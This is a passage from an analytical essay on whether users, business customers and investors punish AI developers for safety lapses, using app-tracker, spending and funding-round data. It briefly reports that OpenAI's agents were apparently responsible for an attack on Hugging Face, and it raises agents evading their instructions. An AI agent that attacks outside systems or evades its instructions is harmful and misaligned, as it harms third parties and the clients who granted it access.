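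The most likely explanation is that Sensor Tower averaged the daily percentage changes. That average is positive even when uninstalls fluctuate without growing overall. If uninstalls rise by half one day and fall by a third the next, they return to their original level, but the average daily change is about +8%. If so, the 9% mostly reflects how much uninstalls vary from day to day and doesn't measure how many users ChatGPT normally loses.

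Saturday's 775% rise in one-star reviews of ChatGPT also looks less dramatic in absolute terms. The only absolute number in Lee's post is for Monday 2 March, when ChatGPT received over 5,000 one-star reviews. That was 480% more than on Sunday, and Sunday's total was double Saturday's. If she counted all of them in the same way, there were roughly 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday, so Saturday's rise would amount to fewer than 400 extra reviews. Downloads had risen by 14% on Friday, so even after falling for two days they were only about 6% below Thursday's level.

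The number of people who kept using ChatGPT is a more useful measure. US daily users of the app fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but many people use it for work or study and presumably open it less at weekends. Lee puts the fall at 2% compared with the previous week. She also reports that website visits on Sunday were down 17% from the previous week, but the date she compares against, 23 February, was a Monday, so the weekend may explain some of that fall too.

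Claude's rise up the charts also needs careful interpretation, because an app's chart position depends on how fast people are downloading it and hardly at all on how many already have it. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude about 149,000 times and ChatGPT about 124,000 times, according to estimates by Appfigures, another tracking company, reproduced in ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic's Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026). Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

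The trackers disagree on when Claude moved ahead. Appfigures had it leading on 28 February, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash*, but a third company, Apptopia, still had ChatGPT in front that day and the next. All of these figures are estimates, and small differences between them mean little.

### Counting the boycott

QuitGPT, the campaign that urged people to leave, started in early February, weeks before the Pentagon deal, as Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported. Its main complaints were political. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, and the US immigration agency ICE was recruiting staff with a tool built on ChatGPT. But according to Futurism, the organisers also wrote that ChatGPT harms mental health and that many employees had left because of the leadership's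 "lies, deception and recklessness".

QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March and later 2.5 million. Much of the first total was unrelated to the Pentagon deal. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an earlier count of 700,000, and a commenter on the post had put the number above 1.2 million by 27 February. That leaves at most about 300,000 who joined over the weekend of the deal.

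The campaign's total includes people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or merely shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The total later reached four million, which the campaign said it had compiled from signatures, social media shares and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. *Raving Against the Machine*, an article sympathetic to the boycott, reported this as four million people who had cancelled subscriptions, although the organisers' own estimate of cancellations, also unverified, was a little over 200,000.

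Even if all 2.5 million had been regular users who left for good, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The 200,000 cancellations matter more because subscribers bring in money. Futurism reported that OpenAI expected the number of people on its $20 plan to fall by roughly 80%, to nine million, as it introduced a cheaper one. That implies about 45 million subscribers before the change, so OpenAI would have lost around 0.4% of them to the boycott. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, while the Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. Some of the 200,000 had also cancelled before the contract existed.

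### The months after

The wave of ChatGPT uninstalls lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower post (Huang, 2026), reports that uninstalls between 28 February and 3 March were about three times the average of the previous 30 days, and that they peaked at a similar level in the week of 9 to 15 March before subsiding. Sensor Tower figures cited by Futurism show uninstalls up 413% in March and 132% in April compared with the same months of 2025, though ChatGPT also had more users who could delete it than a year before.

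Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs, compares ChatGPT with its rivals by their shares of the people in the US who use one of the main chatbot apps on a given day.

| App | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.5% | Not given |

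ChatGPT lost 3.3 percentage points of market share in March, the month of the revolt. It had lost the same amount in February, when the Pentagon contract was in the news for only the last two days, and in April the decline almost stopped. The decline had begun long before the contract became news. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported a fall from 69.1% to 45.3% over the year to January. If the contract sped up the decline, the effect is too small to detect in these figures.

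Claude's daily users rose by 167% in March, according to Apptopia, and its market share kept growing in April, while the market as a whole shrank by 1.5%. Most of the new users therefore stayed, which is impressive because half of all casual users of AI apps drop out in any given month.

Huang says that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, but the market shares suggest that they account for only part of Claude's growth. Since the whole market grew by 5% in March, ChatGPT's daily users must have fallen by about 3%, which on a rough calculation equals only a fifth of Claude's gain. The number of people who switched could be higher, because new ChatGPT users may have replaced some of those who left, or lower, because some people left for Gemini or stopped using chatbots. Many others probably use two apps.

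Surveys also give some support for Claude's rise in the app trackers' data. Epoch AI, a research institute, worked with the pollster Ipsos to ask representative samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% on 3 to 5 March, 4.4% ten days later and 4.3% in early April. It was the only service with a statistically significant upward trend, but the result was marginal (p = 0.045) and would not have been significant after correcting for the number of services in the survey. The first wave took place after the deal, so there is no earlier measurement for comparison. Epoch AI tested only for increases, so the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT lost users.

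The dispute may not have caused all of Claude's growth. Anthropic had been advertising heavily. Its first Super Bowl advertisement, on 8 February, mocked ChatGPT for carrying ads and helped to raise Claude's downloads from about 62,000 to 225,000 a day, according to Ariel in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*. Anthropic had also just made switching easier by releasing a feature that imports a user's history from another chatbot. In its March brief, Apptopia concluded that Claude's success was largely due to a better product and advertising, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny".

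However, Apptopia wrote that before it had the March figures. When they arrived, its head of research described the tripling of Claude's users as "a step function, not a trend line", and gradual product improvements don't usually cause a sudden jump. The timing also suggests that the dispute played a part, since Claude's downloads rose by 37% on the Friday of the dispute and by 51% on the Saturday. Most plausibly, the dispute brought in many people who had recently seen Claude advertised, and they stayed because they liked it.

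ChatGPT meanwhile kept growing worldwide. It passed one billion monthly users in May, by Sensor Tower's count, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, a third more than in February. Even in the spring, its downloads were 14% higher than a year earlier. One reason is that the revolt was mainly American. Another is that new and returning users can replace those who leave. According to Apptopia, about a tenth of the people who have never used an AI app try one each month, and about a quarter of those who have stopped come back. The chatbot market is therefore far from Klein and Leffler's model, in which every buyer hears of the cheating and stays away for good.

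The heaviest users, who matter most to OpenAI, are also the least likely to leave. Apptopia found that almost none of the heaviest users of AI apps stop using them from one month to the next, though some use them less. Casual users often come and go, so some of the people who announced they were quitting ChatGPT would probably have left without a boycott.

### Grok gained users during its scandal

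OpenAI's users had a political reason to leave and a rival to move to. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a moral reason to leave that was at least as strong. In a scandal that began in late December 2025, Grok publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Regulators in several countries reacted, and the scandal was in the news for weeks.

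Grok's share of the US market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Apptopia data cited in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Apptopia's own brief gives a rise from 12% to 15.2%, presumably because it covers a different set of apps, but the increase is about the same. AIgazine's *Grok AI sees 29% user surge and 43% download jump* cites data from Similarweb, which measures traffic to apps and websites, showing that Grok's monthly users rose from about 47 million to just over 60 million in January and its downloads from 11 million to 16 million.

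Grok had already been growing for three months, so the scandal may not have caused any of this growth. But some of it may have come from people who wanted the feature that the scandal publicized. Kantrowitz (2026) pointed out that downloads surged just as the news broke that Grok would undress people on request. The timing alone doesn't prove a connection, but the usual model of reputation, in which customers leave a firm that has harmed people, leaves out the possibility that a scandal attracts them. In this case, some customers were doing the harm themselves, using a tool that xAI gave them.

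In March, Grok's share fell to 13.5% and its downloads dropped by 13%. Competition seems a likelier cause than a delayed reaction to Grok's image tool, because the declines came two months after xAI had restricted the tool and in the same month that Claude's users nearly tripled.

### What sends users away

Apptopia's figures for the previous year allow a crude check on whether users leave over accusations about testing and disclosure. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all faced complaints about late or missing safety documents. Between January 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily US app users fell by 24 percentage points, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%.

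xAI, whose breach was the clearest of the three, grew fastest. Each company might have grown more if it had kept its pledges, but no one can observe that. Any effect of the missing documents was tiny compared with the effects of new products, Google's ability to put Gemini on every Android phone, and Grok's place inside a large social network.

On Tuesday 24 February, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, probably the best-known promise any developer had made. That Friday, it refused the Pentagon's terms. People who cared about safety pledges therefore had reasons both to leave Claude and to join it, and its daily users nearly tripled in the following month. Approval of the refusal may have hidden some departures over the dropped pledge, but if so, there were too few to slow the growth.

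The two events differed at almost every step between a breach and a loss of customers. Nearly everyone who follows the news heard about the Pentagon deal within a day, and they could form an opinion on it without interpreting a clause about long-range autonomy. A competitor had just taken the opposite position and visibly suffered for it. QuitGPT told people that switching took ten seconds. By contrast, to leave over a missing system card, a user has to know what one is, accept the critics' reading of the pledge over the company's, and find a developer with a better record.

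The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a good test of whether a dramatic safety failure can drive users away when a late document can't, because it was easy to understand and OpenAI did not dispute that its agents were probably responsible. But the trackers' figures above end in the spring, before the attack. OpenAI's September total makes a mass departure very unlikely, though it would not show a loss of a few per cent in the United States. The attack also differed from the Pentagon dispute in that it did not directly harm ChatGPT's users and no rival had just made a sacrifice to avoid doing what OpenAI did.

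Safety disputes might still matter to users indirectly. The QuitGPT organisers included the complaints of former OpenAI employees in their case, and years of such stories may have made people readier to believe the worst when the Pentagon deal came along. One subscriber who cancelled told a reporter that Brockman's donation was "the straw that broke the camel's back", which implies that the subscriber already had other grievances. The app data can't separate this gradual loss of trust from the event that prompted people to leave, so safety disputes may have contributed a little more to the departures than the timing suggests.

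The revolt also seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct before the company could have lost much. By Monday 2 March, US daily users were down by perhaps 2%. Altman had already conceded that the announcement was a mistake, and OpenAI was renegotiating the contract to state that its AI should not be used for surveillance of Americans and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not rely on it. He can't have known by then how many subscribers he would lose. He was reacting to bad publicity, to fear of a larger revolt, or to his staff, whom he was about to address at a company-wide meeting.

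## Whether business customers leave

Losing a large business customer can hurt an AI developer far more than losing a single subscriber. Ramp issues corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, and 1% of those businesses account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The New Republic (2026) reported that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Companies of that size also employ lawyers and security staff who could check whether a supplier has kept its promises, though whether they do depends on how the company buys AI.

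### How a company buys AI

A business customer typically starts with a trial, in which staff test the product on their own work. The security team then checks how the supplier stores and protects data, while the lawyers negotiate what the supplier may do with that data and who pays if something goes wrong. Once both sides have signed, engineers connect the model to the customer's other software. When the contract runs out, the customer renews it, asks for better terms or leaves.

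A buyer that cared about safety pledges could ask to see the developer's safety framework and test results during the review. The buyer could also write a pledge into the contract, with the right to leave or claim compensation if the developer broke it, and check at renewal whether the developer had kept it. A court could enforce that pledge, so it would no longer depend on reputation alone.

Staff often start using an AI product before their company reviews it, so they may not want to give it up by the time the lawyers see a contract. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers. It estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, against 7% for other software, and that the share may be close to 40% if it includes staff who pay with their own cards. Companies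 that seriously consider an AI product put it into use 47% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary software. Anthropic relies on individual users to bring Claude into companies. In its share prospectus, quoted by The New Republic, it calls individual consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude push for it at work.

When business customers do review an AI developer, they seem to focus on risks to themselves. Morgan Stanley asked 200 executives which AI risk was most material, and 56% named data-related risks such as privacy, cybersecurity and discrimination, according to Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains*. Only 41% said their company had fully put in place formal procedures for testing and validating models. A company that doesn't yet test the models it uses is unlikely to examine how a developer tests them for bioweapons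 knowledge. Contracts are similarly limited because they divide liability between buyer and seller, neither of whom represents the public.

Many large companies buy access to AI models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, without dealing with the developer (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 senior executives and found that 65% preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft may rely on Microsoft to vet OpenAI.

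Pledges to apply safeguards against misalignment protect buyers directly. Companies increasingly use agents, which can open files, run programs and send messages without a person approving each step. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts agents at 80% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. If an agent evades its instructions, the first to be harmed may be the client that gave it access. Clients that use agents therefore have a selfish reason to care whether OpenAI applied its safeguards, which they don't have for most other pledges.

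The best-documented case of a developer's policy putting off business customers concerned the customers' own data. In 2026 Anthropic told users of Fable, its high-end model, that it would keep their data for 30 days. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that Kharazian suggested this policy and the model's cost had held Fable back. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus. Customers seem to have reacted to the change in how long a supplier kept their data, though they had shown no visible reaction to a missing system card.

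### Who has the business

Ramp publishes a monthly index of the share of its business customers that pay each developer. The table combines Ramp's updates from *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) to Kharazian's post of November 2026. The July and September 2026 figures are inferred from the changes Ramp reported a month later.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
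| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| *New method* | | |
| May 2026 | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September 2026 | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp changed its method with the May figures, so the jump between April and May is not real growth. Using the old method, *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April. But the monthly changes in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), the first update to use the new method, imply that OpenAI was still about a point ahead that month.

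The index covers more than 70,000 American businesses, many of them in technology. It leaves out free tools, employees' personal accounts, and large corporations that manage their spending through other providers. It also counts paying customers without measuring how much they pay, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes. Because 52% of the businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic use both, the index can miss shifts in spending between them. A client that moved nine-tenths of its work from OpenAI to Anthropic but kept one ChatGPT subscription would still count as an OpenAI customer.

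Surveys by investors fill some of these gaps but have an obvious bias. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates companies' spending on model APIs, the interfaces that let customers' software call a model. It estimates that Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and then recovered to 31%. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found in January 2026 that OpenAI still received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Of the companies in its sample, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's.

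Each investor found the company it had invested in ahead, but the two surveys also covered different markets. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed large companies, many of which had adopted OpenAI's models early, and excluded startups that make coding tools. Those startups buy a lot of API access, and many prefer Claude. Both surveys show that Anthropic gained a lot of ground in 2025.

Menlo's figures for the following year don't suggest that customers penalized OpenAI. Its share rose by four points between the 2025 and 2026 reports, even though in that time it accepted the Pentagon contract, it faced the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and its agents attacked Hugging Face. Google's share fell by 12 points, although its alleged breaches were mostly about late documents.

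### Safety or better code

Anthropic has presented itself as the safety-conscious developer since its early days, so its rise could be a reward for that reputation. Survey evidence gives this limited support. In Menlo's 2024 survey, 46% of organisations cited "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, slightly more than cited price (44%) or performance (42%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). This was the most common answer, but it combined security with safety, so a company worried about leaking its customers' records would have chosen it too.

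By the middle of 2025, performance had become the main reason businesses chose a supplier. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) and concluded that they consistently paid for the best model even when cheaper ones were available. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. The executives in Wang, Kahl and Xu's survey also cited rapid gains in capability as their reason for adopting Claude.

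Anthropic's growth also followed its models more closely than its pledges. It first promised to pause in September 2023, when it had 12% of the market for the year. Menlo dates Anthropic's momentum to the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that programmers liked. Anthropic's share of the coding market reached 42% by mid-2025 and 54% by the end of the year, against 21% for OpenAI.

Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI led in chatbots, customer support and managing company knowledge. If buyers were rewarding safety, Anthropic should do well wherever a mistake by the model would hurt the buyer, including in customer support, where it would embarrass the buyer in public. Ramp's data shows a similar pattern by industry. *What drives AI adoption?* (Ramp Economics Lab, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic was ahead by nine points in the information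 sector, which includes software, by six in finance and by three in professional services. OpenAI led in every other sector.

Kharazian made the best case for the opposite view in Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, written in spring 2026. He considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools roughly equal and OpenAI's cheaper, yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of the first-time buyers who chose between them. He suggested that Claude had become "cool" and that the backlash over the Pentagon contract had helped. One of the new Claude users he mentioned was Brian Schatz, the senator whose office had published the letter asking OpenAI about its 20% pledge.

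This explanation may be right for some buyers in March. But Anthropic's record gain in February, which Kharazian was trying to explain, came almost entirely before the Pentagon dispute peaked on the 27th. Being fashionable is also different from being trusted to keep a pledge, though such trust may help make a company fashionable. Whatever loyalty Claude had earned did not stop customers from trying a better product. In August Kharazian attributed OpenAI's renewed growth to its latest products' appeal to developers. In the week of 7 September, just after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, spending on its models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024.

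Better models therefore explain most of Anthropic's gains. A reputation for safety may have won it some close contests, especially when the rival was getting bad press, but the surveys don't measure that effect separately.

### Anthropic after the dropped pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. If business customers had valued the promise, the company's growth should have slowed in the following months. In March, Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose by more than six percentage points, the largest monthly gain Ramp had recorded for the company, even though the Pentagon had just designated it a security risk.

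Anthropic's revenue grew even faster. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to the prospectus figures in Walter, Kurschat and Stephan's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the third quarter's growth at about 45% over the second. These figures imply revenue of roughly $4.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so sales more than doubled in the first full quarter after the rewrite.

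Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week as the rewrite, so, as with ordinary users, customers who approved of the refusal may have offset some who left over the rewrite. Anthropic also lacked the computing power in the spring to serve everyone who wanted to pay, and Kharazian wrote that it was turning revenue away. Waiting customers could take up the capacity of any who left in protest, so the rewrite could have offended some buyers and still cost Anthropic almost nothing.

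Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames disappointing models, Fable's data retention and strong competition from OpenAI, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. The slowdown could be a delayed reaction to the dropped pledge, but that reaction would have come only after the fastest growth in the company's history.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's growth was slow in the first half of 2026, before the attack, and recovered afterwards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that growth began to accelerate after GPT-5.6 Sol launched in June, and he also credited the company's coding tools and ChatGPT Work, its productivity application (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Brockman has an interest in crediting the company's products, but the timing in the spending data supports his account.

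Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI finished the third quarter with a net run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $50 billion. This was 77% more than a year earlier, and sales to businesses had more than doubled. It was far below the nearly $70 billion that Axios had reported in September, but even the lower figure makes a mass departure of business customers after July unlikely.

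OpenAI may still have lost a small share of its customers, and Ramp's monthly figures are more useful for detecting that. August was the first full month after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, OpenAI's share of businesses rose by 0.09 percentage points that month and Anthropic's by 0.34. If the attack caused the whole difference, OpenAI would have lost a quarter of a percentage point, or about one in 160 of its customers on Ramp.

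Even that estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic had been growing faster before the attack. Between May and July it gained about 2.5 points and OpenAI only 0.2, so the gap between their growth rates shrank in August. In September OpenAI gained about 0.8 points and Anthropic gained none. The release of Astra that month may have hidden some losses, and customers on annual contracts may not yet have had a chance to leave. But spending through OpenRouter, where developers can change models from one request to the next, moved towards OpenAI.

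The most likely case of a business penalty is the 2.9-point fall in OpenAI's share on Ramp in April. This would fit companies leaving over the Pentagon contract, if they needed a month or two to cancel. But the share had peaked in December, and OpenAI was also losing buyers to Claude's coding tools. The fall may also have been smaller than reported, because Ramp changed its method the next month to capture more of what companies were paying OpenAI and Anthropic.

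### Customers who leave quietly

Ramp's data is anonymous and the surveys report only totals, so a client that cancelled over a safety lapse could not be identified unless it spoke publicly. Most companies have little reason to criticise a supplier they may need again. The index also covers only businesses, so it would not show an insurer refusing to cover a developer's models or a government department declining to buy Grok.

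Grok's sales to businesses were too small in early 2026 for the image scandal to have much visible effect on them. Fewer than 2% of Ramp's customers paid xAI in February, and Ramp described the share as steady. By October, 6.3% were paying the company, now called SpaceXAI, and Kharazian wrote that it was the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. He attributed the growth to good coding tools and a popular agent. xAI may have lost potential customers because of the scandal, but businesses did not stay away for long once the product improved.

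Most of these customers could switch easily. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three families of models, and Ramp found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI supplier. Work that a company has built around one model is harder to move, and Wang, Kahl and Xu think that switching costs are rising. Still, a buyer with accounts at three developers can punish one of them by sending it less work, without cancelling anything. Few seem to have done so, which suggests that the others didn't hear of the breaches, didn't believe the accusations or didn't think the breaches affected them.

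The same survey found that large companies trusted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic more than they had two years earlier. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. In that period, OpenAI was accused of not giving its superalignment team the chips it had promised, developers were accused of publishing model cards late, and xAI of publishing a placeholder as its safety framework. The executives probably meant that they trusted the companies with their data, and the accusations gave them no reason to change their minds about that.

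A few very large customers could still get more safety concessions than the rest of the market does. If one of Anthropic's two biggest clients asked for an audit or a contractual promise about safety, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse, and outsiders might never hear of it. But such clients often have other interests in the developer. Microsoft, probably one of the two, also sells Claude through its cloud service and agreed to buy Anthropic shares in a private placement when the company went public in November.

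## Whether private investors hold back

OpenAI can't pay for its chips and data centres out of its sales. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, not counting $2.6 billion in shares paid to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Investors have to cover such losses, so they could slow OpenAI down more effectively than most customers could. Large investors are also few enough that each can question the company privately before investing.

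Investors have less reason than customers to object to a broken pledge, because they own a share of whatever the company gains from it. If a developer made an extra $200 million by skipping its safety tests, that gain would go to its shareholders. An investor who cares only about returns will offer less for the shares only if customers, staff or courts seem likely to cost the company more than it gained. A fall in valuation would therefore mostly reflect those expected losses, and adding it to them would count the same money twice.

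### How a funding round sets a valuation

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares. One or two lead investors usually negotiate the share price, and others then decide whether to buy at that price. The company's valuation is the share price multiplied by its number of shares.

If a developer has one billion shares and the lead investor agrees to pay $100 for each new one, the existing shares are worth $100 billion, which is the pre-money valuation. If investors buy $10 billion of new shares, the post-money valuation is $110 billion and the new investors own 9.1% of the company. If distrust cuts the price to $90, the developer has to issue about 111 million shares instead of 100 million to raise the same sum. The new investors then own 10%, and the earlier shareholders bear the loss.

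Distrust could also make the round smaller, keep particular investors out or lead them to set conditions. The price may be the least sensitive sign of distrust, because the keenest buyers set it. Sceptics can sell their shares or bet against a company on a stock exchange, but in a private round they can only stay out. If 20 funds out of 200 are keen enough to fill the round, the other 180 have no effect on the price. Investors may also accept a high price in return for terms that outsiders don't see, such as a right to get their money back before other shareholders.

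### Prices after the accusations

The table sets the main funding rounds beside the accusations and incidents that preceded them.

| Developer and date | Amount | Valuation | Accusations and incidents since the previous round listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Superalignment team disbanded, allegedly without its promised computing power |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Dispute over its plan to become a for-profit company |
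| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion, paid to staff who sold shares | $500 billion | GPT-4.1 released without a system card |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | GPT-5.3-Codex, Pentagon contract |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion, first part | $1.25 trillion, pre-money | Attack on Hugging Face, training pauses, shelved model |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion, according to press reports | Late safety framework, Grok images |
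| Anthropic, 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | None of the main cases |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Pause pledge dropped on 24 February |

OpenAI's valuation rose each time it was accused of breaking its safety pledges. Early in 2024, before Sutskever and Leike left, investors bought shares from its staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. In October, five months after they resigned, its pre-money valuation was about $150 billion, which was about 75% higher.

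OpenAI's March 2026 funding round allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In February, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026). At the end of that month, users began deleting ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract. OpenAI closed the round on 31 March with $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore still $730 billion, so investors added $12 billion after February without getting a discount. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (its title uses Singapore dollars) reported that more than $3 billion of the total came from individuals who invested through their banks.

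xAI announced its round on 6 January, while Grok was still undressing people in photographs. It had raised $5 billion more than its target, at about the price that the press had reported in November. The scandal was only about two weeks old, though, so most investors had probably already committed. A later investment is slightly better evidence. The Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into the same round, and the deal became public in February, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By then the scandal was well known, although Humain may have agreed to invest before it began.

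Anthropic's valuation rose fastest, just after the company gave up its promise to pause. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* reported a valuation of $965 billion in May. Even if that includes the $65 billion of new money, the existing shares were worth about 2.4 times as much as in February. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, which probably explains most of the rise. Some investors may also have welcomed the change, since the promise might have forced Anthropic to stop selling its best product while its rivals carried on.

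None of these prices rules out a modest penalty. If dropping the promise had reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, investors would otherwise have valued it at about $1.02 trillion in May, and no outsider could have detected the loss.

### The round that fell short

OpenAI's next round went much less well. On 16 September 2026 the Financial Times reported early talks at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. Bloomberg reported that by the end of the month OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In late October the valuation under discussion fell to $1.25 trillion, and on 30 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI cuts its funding round target to $20bn, FT reports*).

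OpenAI had received the first $11 billion by 6 November. CNBC put the total at $15 billion about a week later, but on 1 December the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

The cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion was $150 billion, or 10.7%, but it's unclear whether $1.4 trillion is the right starting point. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the higher figure came from a media report, not the company, while two investors said the first request was $1.5 trillion. The final valuation was 16.7% below $1.5 trillion but about 4% above the $1.2 trillion in the first press report. OpenAI's existing shares were still worth about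 47% more than at the end of the March round.

The shortfall is stronger evidence that investors held back. The first payment was only 37% of the original target and roughly equal to one quarter's operating loss. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client was interested and that getting existing investors to take part had taken "lots of arm twisting". Stephan's *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (2026) describes this complete lack of interest as a first for an AI developer's funding round.

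### What put investors off

Some investors reduced their commitments because AI stocks were falling, according to the Financial Times. On 30 October the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, was 7.8% below its record of 6 October. If OpenAI's value normally moves one for one with the index, the index's fall accounts for all but 2.9 percentage points of the price cut, or about $41 billion.

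However, the dates don't quite match. OpenAI cut its price the week before, and the Nasdaq fell 2.9% on 30 October alone. The index had closed only about 5% below its record the previous day, which would leave more of the cut unexplained.

However, shares in AI companies usually swing more than the index. If they moved about 1.4 times as much (a beta of 1.4), the Nasdaq's 7.8% fall would be enough to account for the whole cut. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers use, lost 21.4% in the month to 6 November. The valuation expected for Anthropic's stock market listing also fell 25%, from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. This comparison is loose because the $2 trillion was never a negotiated price, but it doesn't suggest that investors marked OpenAI down more than its closest rival. It would miss any effect of the attack on Hugging Face that hit all AI developers equally.

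OpenAI had also damaged investors' confidence in its accounts. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's revenue run rate was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month earlier. The valuation fell by a much smaller proportion than the revenue figure. At $1.25 trillion, investors paid 25 times revenue, whereas a valuation of $1.4 trillion on $70 billion of revenue would have been 20 times.

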